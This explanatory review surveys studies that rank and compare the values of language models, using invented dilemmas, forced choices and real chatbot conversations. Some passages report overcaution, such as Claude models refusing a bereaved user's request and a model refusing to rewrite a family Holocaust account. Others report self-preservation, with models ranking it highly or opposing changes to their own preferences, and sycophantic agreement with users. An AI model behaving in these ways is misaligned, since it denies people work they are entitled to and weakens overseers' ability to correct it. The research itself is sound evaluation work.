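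Three judge models also checked whether the five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's own rules. The judges faulted all five on 0.7% of the requests where the five disagreed least, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence of contradictory or ambiguous rules, and they found clear examples of both. However, some of the requests with the most disagreement may just be harder, making mistakes more likely for every model.

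### What each developer's models favour

Claude Opus 4 also listed the values that set each model's reply apart from the others, and the researchers sorted these into 26 categories. On the high-disagreement requests, Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's models for efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 for emotional depth. Grok's profile is less clear, because Zhang and colleagues elsewhere group it with OpenAI's models on efficiency. They tested only one model each from Google and xAI, so these traits may not extend to either developer's other models.

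We can't infer from Claude Opus 4's answer to the pricing example that Anthropic's models generally put equity before profit. The example sets business effectiveness against social equity, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern by developer for either value, although some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as others.

The counts also show only how often a value appeared, not which value it beat. They come only from requests on which the models disagreed, so they make the models look more different than they would in ordinary use.

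Refusals may explain part of Claude's ethical profile. Claude models declined potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models, usually with an explanation and an alternative. OpenAI's o3 refused flatly most often. When a bereaved user asked for a letter in the voice of their late father, three Claude models declined, while other models treated the request as harmless. A judge could count those refusals as ethical responsibility, but the user might see them as a lack of compassion.

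### Ranking 3,302 values

Tim, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, treated each of the 43,960 requests as a contest between its two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each language model's results, which gave a ranking of 3,302 values. Many of the invented users in these requests take a side, so a value could rise in the ranking just because more users supported it. Tim added a correction for this slanted wording. A common way to do this is to add a number *c*, the effect of the wording, to the difference between the two values' scores. This number is positive if the user favours the first value, negative if the user favours the second, and zero if the request is neutral. With equal scores and *c* = 1, the first value wins 73% of the time.

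Political sensitivity and respect for copyright ranked very high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for Grok 4. GPT-4.1-mini favoured values such as customer service orientation and success with clients. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lowest-ranked values included manipulation and "moral disregard". Among values that sound undesirable, self-preservation ranked relatively high for Claude models, and "psychological control" ranked high for Grok. Tim warns that such labels are hard to interpret without reading the requests behind them. Grok's result, for instance, might come from writing dark fiction at users' request.

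The ranking of a model that often refuses may also partly reflect its refusals. In one scored exchange, a user who claimed to be helping police with a cold case asked how investigators recover deleted files. The request set "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical details and scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. If the higher score wins, the reply counts as a win for legal justice, although it favoured neither value.

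Tim tested the rankings 50 times, each time fitting them to a random 90% of the requests and predicting the results of the rest. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would give 50%. Even when a ranking predicts well overall, the exact positions of values are probably unreliable, because each value appears in only about 27 requests on average (2 × 43,960 / 3,302).

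Tim also had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with four of the more predictable models. It tested 20 pairs of values, chosen because the rankings implied large differences. The rankings did better than chance at predicting which value a model would express more strongly, but they did less well for GPT-4.1-mini, whose preferences were weaker. GPT-4.1-mini put "dramatic craft" 1.73 points above "narrative restraint", which implies that dramatic craft wins about 85% of the time. Grok's gap of 7.10 points implies more than 99.9%. Differences between models also appeared in the conversations, but only for some pairs of models.

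Appealing to a model's favourite values did not generally make it accept borderline requests. Tim suggests that training can instil firm rules that override other values. But the test was weak. Grok ranked "academic excellence" highly, so in one request the user asked for reasons why women are terrible drivers and then boasted about a calculus exam, which gave Grok no real reason to help.

### Sixteen values in dilemmas about AI

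A list of thousands of values leaves little data for each. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses only 16 values, drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Its test, LitmusValues, contains 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. In one, an AI that teaches creative writing finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay, but its instructions cover only technical grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to alert a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

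Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labelled the values behind each action, so every choice counted as a win for some values and a loss for others. The researchers turned these results into Elo ratings, as used to rank chess players. All the leading models ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. They differed most clearly on care, which was in the top three for Gemini and DeepSeek but 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude.

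Creativity may rank low mainly because models avoid dangerous actions. The dilemmas concern AI risks such as deception and power-seeking, and actions linked to creativity were 2.89 times as likely as others to involve power-seeking. A cautious model would therefore rank creativity low even if it preferred unusual ideas when writing a story. The same caution may raise privacy's rank, since privacy violations are one of the seven risks in the dilemmas.

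The ratings did predict scores on HarmBench, a separate test that measures how well models resist harmful requests. Across 28 models, those with higher ratings for privacy tended to score better (rank correlation 0.51), while those with higher ratings for care tended to score worse (−0.48). Six of the 16 values correlated with the scores at a statistically significant level, compared with about one expected by chance. However, many of the models belong to the same families, so there are fewer than 28 independent cases.

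Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 values when asked, but first in the dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With so few values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the stated rankings were no guide to the models' choices, and the negative signs don't establish that the models reversed their stated priorities.

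### Coherence across 500 outcomes

A model's choices could contradict each other even if it has a favourite in every conflict. For example, it might prefer a kayak to a horse, a horse to a coffee mug, and the mug to the kayak. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models for such contradictions. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models chose one event from each pair they were shown by answering only "A" or "B", ten times in each order.

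The researchers then estimated a utility for each event, a number that represents how much the model values it. They used a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry that gives each event an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x beats y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ uses the normal curve to convert the result into a probability. If two events have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the first wins with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

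If a model's choices are coherent, these utilities should predict comparisons that the researchers did not use to estimate them. For GPT-4o, they predicted 92.0% of those comparisons correctly, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The utilities generally fitted more capable models better, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The result rules out random answers, but a model could answer many of the comparisons coherently just by knowing what almost everyone prefers, because the list includes $10, $500,000 and an asteroid disaster.

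Several of the findings have nothing to do with party politics. In choices between $1,000 now and another sum later, GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's tend to. On such a curve, the value of a delayed payment falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

share of value kept after *n* months = 1 / (1 + *kn*)

If *k* is 0.05, a payment keeps 62.5% of its value after one year and 25% after five. If it instead lost 37.5% of its remaining value every year, it would keep less than 10% after five years.

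More capable models were more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but they were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences were reversed. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These findings all come from choices about hypothetical events, and Mazeika and colleagues say that their results don't show that current models resist changes to their values.

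One test had no fixed options and used questions such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities apply to more than choices between two letters, although naming a painting is still a stated preference rather than an action.

### Whether forced choices create preferences

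Making a model answer "A" or "B" produces a ranking even if the model has no preference that would affect its behaviour. This may have happened with GPT-4o, whose apparent ranking of lives by country disappeared when Khan and colleagues used a scale with a neutral option.

Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer. Models sometimes choose "A" whichever option comes first, and the researchers argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has no neutral option. GPT-4o always chose "A" between $3,000 and a car, but had a clear preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as an even split, and the utilities then predict choices much better. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's utilities also stayed similar across seven languages and several wordings. But all these checks still forced the models to choose, so they can't show what the models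 would have done with a neutral option.

Mahajan and colleagues tested this on 24 models by adding the answers "equal preference" and "depends" to LitmusValues. When asked directly about pairs of values, the models chose one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. The remaining stated preferences matched the forced choices in the dilemmas much better than without the neutral options. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. Forcing models to choose thus seems to produce weak or invented preferences alongside firm ones, and the firm ones carry over to the dilemmas.

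When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models almost always gave neutral answers, which left too few choices to rank their values reliably. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models moved from "protective" to "personal" values once they no longer had to choose between two options. A ranking from forced choices may therefore differ from the priorities a model shows in open replies.

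The better format depends on what the researchers want to predict. A chatbot giving advice can usually stay neutral, but an AI agent that finds the student's essay must either alert someone or not, so a forced choice is closer to its situation.

### Making an option better step by step

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, raise a different objection, that fitting utilities to a set of choices doesn't show that the underlying values extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checks, they kept 100 of these seven-step "ladders". They then compared each version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair.

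A ladder passes against a given statement if its win rate never falls from one step to the next. For example, a ladder with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 45%, 75% and 90% fails because the rate drops at the fifth step. Across the 16 model configurations, ladders passed 59.5% of the time on average, ranging from 10.1% for a base model to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When models compared two steps directly, they picked the stronger version 97% of the time, so confusion about which version was better does not explain the failures.

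The test is strict, since one changed answer out of 20 can cause a failure. But it can also be too lenient, because a model that always rejects the ladder's statement, however much the statement improves, has a flat win rate of zero and passes. Claude Opus 4.6's win rates were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect a lack of response to the improvements. The base model had a very low pass rate even though its choices followed the steps closely overall, so the pass rate measures decisiveness as well as coherence.

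Ajavi and colleagues found no clear benefit from model size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini passed 54.1% of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 passed 41.3%. Reasoning raised the rates to 74.3% and 58.6%. It also helped most of the other models, but GLM-4.5 got worse. These results weaken Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with scale, but don't refute it, because the two studies used different models and measures. A model's utilities can predict most of its choices even when many ladders contain small dips.

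Coherence also varied by subject. When the models used reasoning, the average pass rate was 89% for statements about life and species, but 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajavi and colleagues suspect that the models learned from texts that disagree about these subjects. A single coherence score could therefore hide inconsistency on contested values, where a ranking would be most useful.

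### Scenarios and judges supplied by models

Language models wrote the requests, dilemmas and ladders in these studies, and often judged the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their list of values comes from conversations with Claude and that they mainly used Claude models as judges. Both choices could favour values that Claude expresses readily. The models that wrote the requests refused to write many dangerous ones, so serious biological and chemical risks are underrepresented.

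Verdicts can depend on which model is the judge. In the check against OpenAI's rules, Claude Sonnet 4 found a problem with 48.1% of replies, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in modern slang and emojis, and the OpenAI model declined. Gemini's verdict accepted the refusal as in the user's interest, while Claude's faulted it because the user was entitled to have the family's own text rewritten. Each judge had to decide how to weigh respect against autonomy, so the verdicts partly reflect the judges' own values.

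Chiu and colleagues had people review the value labels for 150 of the 3,000 dilemmas. The reviewers rated how well each value supported the action on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.25. These ratings support the labels, but they don't show that the dilemmas are realistic or that the list of values is complete.

Zhang and colleagues' random pairing also makes an obscure conflict, such as legal justice against experience sharing, as likely to be selected as a common one. The rankings can't show how often users ask a chatbot to choose between equity and profit, or which values it expresses when nobody has designed a conflict.

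## Values expressed in real conversations

Researchers can avoid invented questions by reading what a model writes to its users. When a person asks whether to leave a job, the reply gives some weight to security and some to fulfilment, and researchers can note which considerations it relies on. The model can also answer "it depends". The main obstacle is that the conversations are private and the developers hold them. The largest studies therefore come from Anthropic, which analysed conversations with its own model, Claude.

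### From a conversation to a list of values

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, about 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations instead of reading them themselves. One model dropped the conversations with checkable answers, such as the capital of France, and kept those that required judgement, such as "Should I change careers?" This left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample.

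Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that the replies demonstrated, in one to four words each. The researchers counted any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide a reply, even if the reply didn't state it. For example, if a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them, a reply that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", and one that suggests using the time to build new skills expresses "professional growth". The researchers counted users' values only when users stated them outright.

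The method found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies and 2,483 in users' messages. Zhang and colleagues later drew pairs from the values found in Claude's replies for their invented conflicts. The table compares how often Claude and users expressed some of the most frequent values, as shares of the subjective conversations.

| Value | Claude | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | 1.0% or less |
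| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 1.0% or less |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |

The values Claude expressed most often describe good service, which questionnaires about human values hardly cover. The less frequent values depend more on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often in advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Three-quarters of the 3,307 values each made up less than 0.04% of the total.

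### Support and resistance

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also classified how Claude responded to the user's values. Claude supported them in 42.7% of the subjective conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. In the remaining 35.7%, the user expressed no clear values. When users did express clear values, Claude supported them about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve.

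Strong resistance (3.0%) mostly involved users who wanted harmful or explicit content and expressed values such as "rule-breaking". Reframing was most common in conversations about mental health and relationships, where users often expressed a wish for self-improvement and Claude responded with values such as "emotional validation".

The high rate of support doesn't prove that Claude was sycophantic, because it might have given the same answers to users with other opinions. In supportive conversations where the user stated a value, Claude expressed the same value about 20% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted the user. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate. The classifier tended to label conversations "strong support" when the user asked for persuasive text, such as a social media post, so the two-thirds figure probably overstates how often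 Claude agreed with people.

Claude rarely named its values while helping. It stated them more often when it resisted or reframed a request, and these were mostly ethical or about knowledge, such as "harm prevention" and "intellectual honesty". Asking a model to describe its values in a questionnaire might therefore bring out the values it cites when it objects rather than those that shape most of its replies.

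### Why the task has to be held constant

Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of its subjective conversations, compared with 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This gap may partly reflect the different tasks users gave the models, since academic papers and fiction made up an unusually large share of Opus's work. Within creative writing, Opus strongly resisted less often than Sonnet (7.9% against 10.5%). In software development, neither model did so in more than 0.3% of conversations.

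Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" even when the task is similar. This holds for strong support in creative writing (58.7% for Opus, 37.2% for Sonnet) but not in software development, where Opus had the lower rate. A comparison that ignores the task can therefore be wrong about which model has the higher rate.

### Reducing 339 values to four axes

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, adds controls for this problem. The researchers sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, about 5,000 for each combination of three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026.

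The researchers merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked each one as present or absent in every conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so the researchers could control for all three.

Such a control compares each reply with what is usual for that kind of conversation. If replies to bereaved users are typically 0.8 standard deviations warmer than the average reply, a reply to a bereaved user that is 1.0 standard deviation warmer than average counts as only 0.2 warmer. Without this step, a model that received more messages about grief would look warm because of its users.

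Finally, a statistical method identified values that tend to appear together, much as principal component analysis does with the answers behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. It produced four axes.

| Axis | Typical values at the first end | Typical values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth or rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
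| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candor or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimisation |

Only the first two axes are real trade-offs. According to The Decoder, Claude was usually less cautious when it was more deferential and less rigorous when it was warmer. But a single conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution.

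If Claude becomes more deferential when a user states strong convictions, controlling for users' values removes much of that effect from the results. The axes therefore show how a model leans with a given kind of user, but capture little of how readily it defers to the user.

### Three models compared

The next table gives each model's average position, in standard deviations from the average of all conversations.

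| Model | Deference or caution | Warmth or rigor | Depth or brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Deference, 0.14 | Warmth, 0.17 | Brevity, 0.14 |
| Opus 4.6 | Deference, 0.09 | Rigor, 0.10 | Brevity, 0.08 |
| Opus 4.7 | Caution, 0.24 | Rigor, about 0.07 | Depth, 0.23 |

On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards candor and Opus 4.6 towards execution. Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed users' ideas, joked and offered comfort. Opus 4.7 more often warned of risks without being asked, challenged false assumptions and criticised users' work. Opus 4.6 answered directly and did only what users asked.

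The 0.07 for Opus 4.7 is inferred from the other two figures. The three samples are equal in size, so the positions on each axis should cancel out, as they do on the other two axes in the table. The inferred figure conflicts with Anthropic's description of Opus 4.7 as the model that leans furthest towards rigor. Either way, the two Opus models are close together on this axis.

With about 100,000 conversations per model, the larger gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are still small. The widest in the table is 0.38 standard deviations, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference or caution. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. By the same figures, the choice of model accounts for less than 3% of the variation along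 any of the three axes, and nearly all the rest is between conversations with the same model.

After the controls, the four axes together capture about 15% of the remaining variation in the values Claude expressed. By comparison, four axes would capture only a little over 1% if the 339 values were equally variable and unrelated. The 85% they miss includes values that matter in particular situations, as well as errors in the labels. Two models with the same position on all four axes could still give quite different advice about family obligations, for example.

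A small average difference may still add up across millions of conversations, or for someone who uses the same model every day. A single reply from Opus 4.7 may be no more cautious than one from Sonnet 4.6, but a regular user of Opus 4.7 would probably see more warnings over a year.

### The same business plan in Hindi and Russian

Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Candor was highest in Dutch, and execution was highest in Indonesian. Earlier experiments had found that survey answers change with the language, and these results extend that finding to ordinary conversations.

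Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. Claude is more likely to praise the idea in Hindi, and to question the assumptions and ask for evidence in Russian. They may come away with different impressions of how good the plan is. If they are deciding whether to invest their savings, those impressions matter more than the tone of the reply.

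The example is only an illustration, though. The Hindi and Russian conversations came from different people with different requests, and the controls can account only for labelled differences. Two business plans may share a topic label even though one is much weaker. A warmer reply can also list all the same flaws as a stricter one. Researchers could test the example directly by submitting one plan in both languages and asking readers of each reply whether they would invest. Anthropic has not yet measured how any of these differences affect users.

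Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences. Claude's training data may include less text in some languages, or different kinds of writing. Claude may also be following each language's conventions, in which case some of the variation could be desirable. Polite phrasing is ordinary courtesy in many languages, so it is a weak reason to retrain the model. If Claude tended to approve weak plans in one language and challenge them in another, that would be much harder to defend.

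### Claude as the judge of Claude

These studies reflect ordinary use well because the users had real problems and did not know that anyone would measure values. The measurement is less reliable because a Claude model identified the values, and it might readily label replies like its own as helpful. In the 2025 study, the model could answer "none" but did so for only 1.4% of the conversations.

Six people checked the 2025 labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and judged 98.8% of the lists of Claude's values acceptable. This was a lenient test, because the reviewers saw the model's list and decided whether it was reasonable instead of first writing their own to compare with it. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how well the reviewers agreed with one another.

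Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes further weaknesses of its analysis tool. When Claude must name a problem in every conversation, it finds one, however minor. Its summaries can describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", or a correct answer without hedging as "overconfidence". The appendix advises against using such open-ended descriptions to estimate how common a behaviour is. The July study's positions are based on a fixed list of 339 values, which avoids part of this problem, but its descriptions of each model's typical behaviour are open-ended.

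All three models in the July study are Claude models, so a general bias in favour of Claude would mostly cancel out in comparisons between them, but a bias in Sonnet 4.6 towards its own style would not. The comparison of languages could also be skewed, because Sonnet 4.6 might rate the same reply as warmer in Hindi than in Russian. The researchers checked the method by hand and on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but according to The Decoder they could not rule out remaining bias.

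Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the profiles match what its staff and users say about the models. But as The Decoder points out, the company had already described the models in these terms, so the match is not an independent check.

### Values or style

Many of the labels could describe how a reply is written as easily as what it favours. Huang and colleagues apply their method to a conversation from a public collection, in which a user wants shorter product titles for plastic vegetables and fake desserts. The filter classified the conversation as subjective, and the model listed "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence" as the values of the replies. But a short title probably doesn't reveal a preference for efficiency over some other value, because the user had asked for one.

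A similar problem arises when a user asks Claude for a prayer and the model records "religious devotion". Devotion guides the text, but Claude may only be carrying out the request. The researchers' reviewers found such cases difficult.

Brevity is mainly a matter of style, and warmth is partly so. Caution better fits the definition of a value leaning, at least when the warning is about a choice on which sensible people differ. Rigor is in between, because accuracy is better than inaccuracy, but someone who asks for feedback may reasonably prefer encouragement to criticism.

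*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, suggests that accuracy is also hard for a language model to judge. Two people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the same pairs of replies. Gemini agreed with the people 95% of the time on which reply was more long-winded, but only 64% of the time on which was more factually correct, where guessing would give 50%. Replies that Gemini marked as more correct also tended to be longer, more confident and more heavily formatted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be a better judge, but its judgments of "rigor" could likewise reflect a style that looks rigorous.

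### Evidence from outside Anthropic

*Feedback Forensics* also compares models from different developers. The researchers took 500 English user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on competing replies, and sent them to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Every model answered the same prompts, so the comparison needs no statistical control for the task. But it covers new replies to old prompts rather than conversations with real users.

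Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each reply with one from GPT-4o on 40 traits. The researchers score each trait as

strength = κ × relevance

where relevance is the share of prompts on which the judge sees a difference, and κ measures how far its choices depart from chance. Suppose the judge sees a difference in flattery on 60% of prompts and picks the tested model on three-quarters of those. Then κ is (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5, and the strength is 0.3. This equals the share of prompts on which the model was more flattering (45%) minus the share on which it was less so (15%).

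Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.55 for complimenting the user's question, but the later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.03. GPT models fell from 0.20 for GPT-5-Chat to about zero for GPT-5.3-Chat, while the Claude models stayed just below zero. The latest models from all three developers were therefore about as complimentary as GPT-4o. Scores for using bold and italic text varied much more, from −0.50 to 0.71. All ten models scored between −0.06 and 0.11 for raising ethical considerations. Few everyday prompts raise an ethical question, which keeps these scores near zero, so they don't show that the models have similar ethics.

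Findeis and colleagues then repeated the labelling with Claude Haiku 4.5 to see whether judges favour their own developer's models. On average, they did so slightly. Relative to the GPT models, the change of judge lowered the Gemini models' scores by 0.025 and raised the Claude models' by 0.016. The effect on single traits was sometimes much larger. The judges also disagreed for reasons other than favouritism. For casual language, Gemini gave GPT-5.1-Chat 0.03 and Claude gave it 0.63. Favouritism may therefore be a smaller problem for Anthropic's studies than general disagreement between judges about which traits a model shows.

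Public collections of ChatGPT conversations allow simpler measurements. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 conversations and found that ChatGPT began its answers with words like "yes" or "correct" about ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong", according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT has problems saying no*. An opening "yes" may be sycophantic, or it may be the right answer to a question. The sample also isn't typical. According to the Post's account, quoted by beSpacific, users had created links to share these conversations and the Internet Archive had preserved them. People may prefer to share conversations that went well.

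*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) tracks real use over time. Conversations in which participants took up a suggestion ChatGPT initiated became four times as common, and the model increasingly presented itself as human-like. Participants also treated it more often as a companion, so changes in the users may explain part of the trend.

Outsiders still can't check Anthropic's figures against the original conversations. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel complains that there is "no independent source to corroborate" what AI companies publish about usage. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The Oxford team's early results link Claude's warmth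 to more positive users, although cheerful users may also draw warmer replies. The teams received only totals and summaries written by Claude, so they depended on the same kind of labelling.

Researchers could repeat the 2025 study without Anthropic's help, because Huang and colleagues published their prompts and their list of values. They could use *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which contains 142,808 publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues used these conversations to study whether users got what they wanted, how the chatbots cite sources and how usage changes, but not to compare values. Comparing values would require judges from several developers. It would also require the same controls for task and topic, because people bring different requests to each chatbot.
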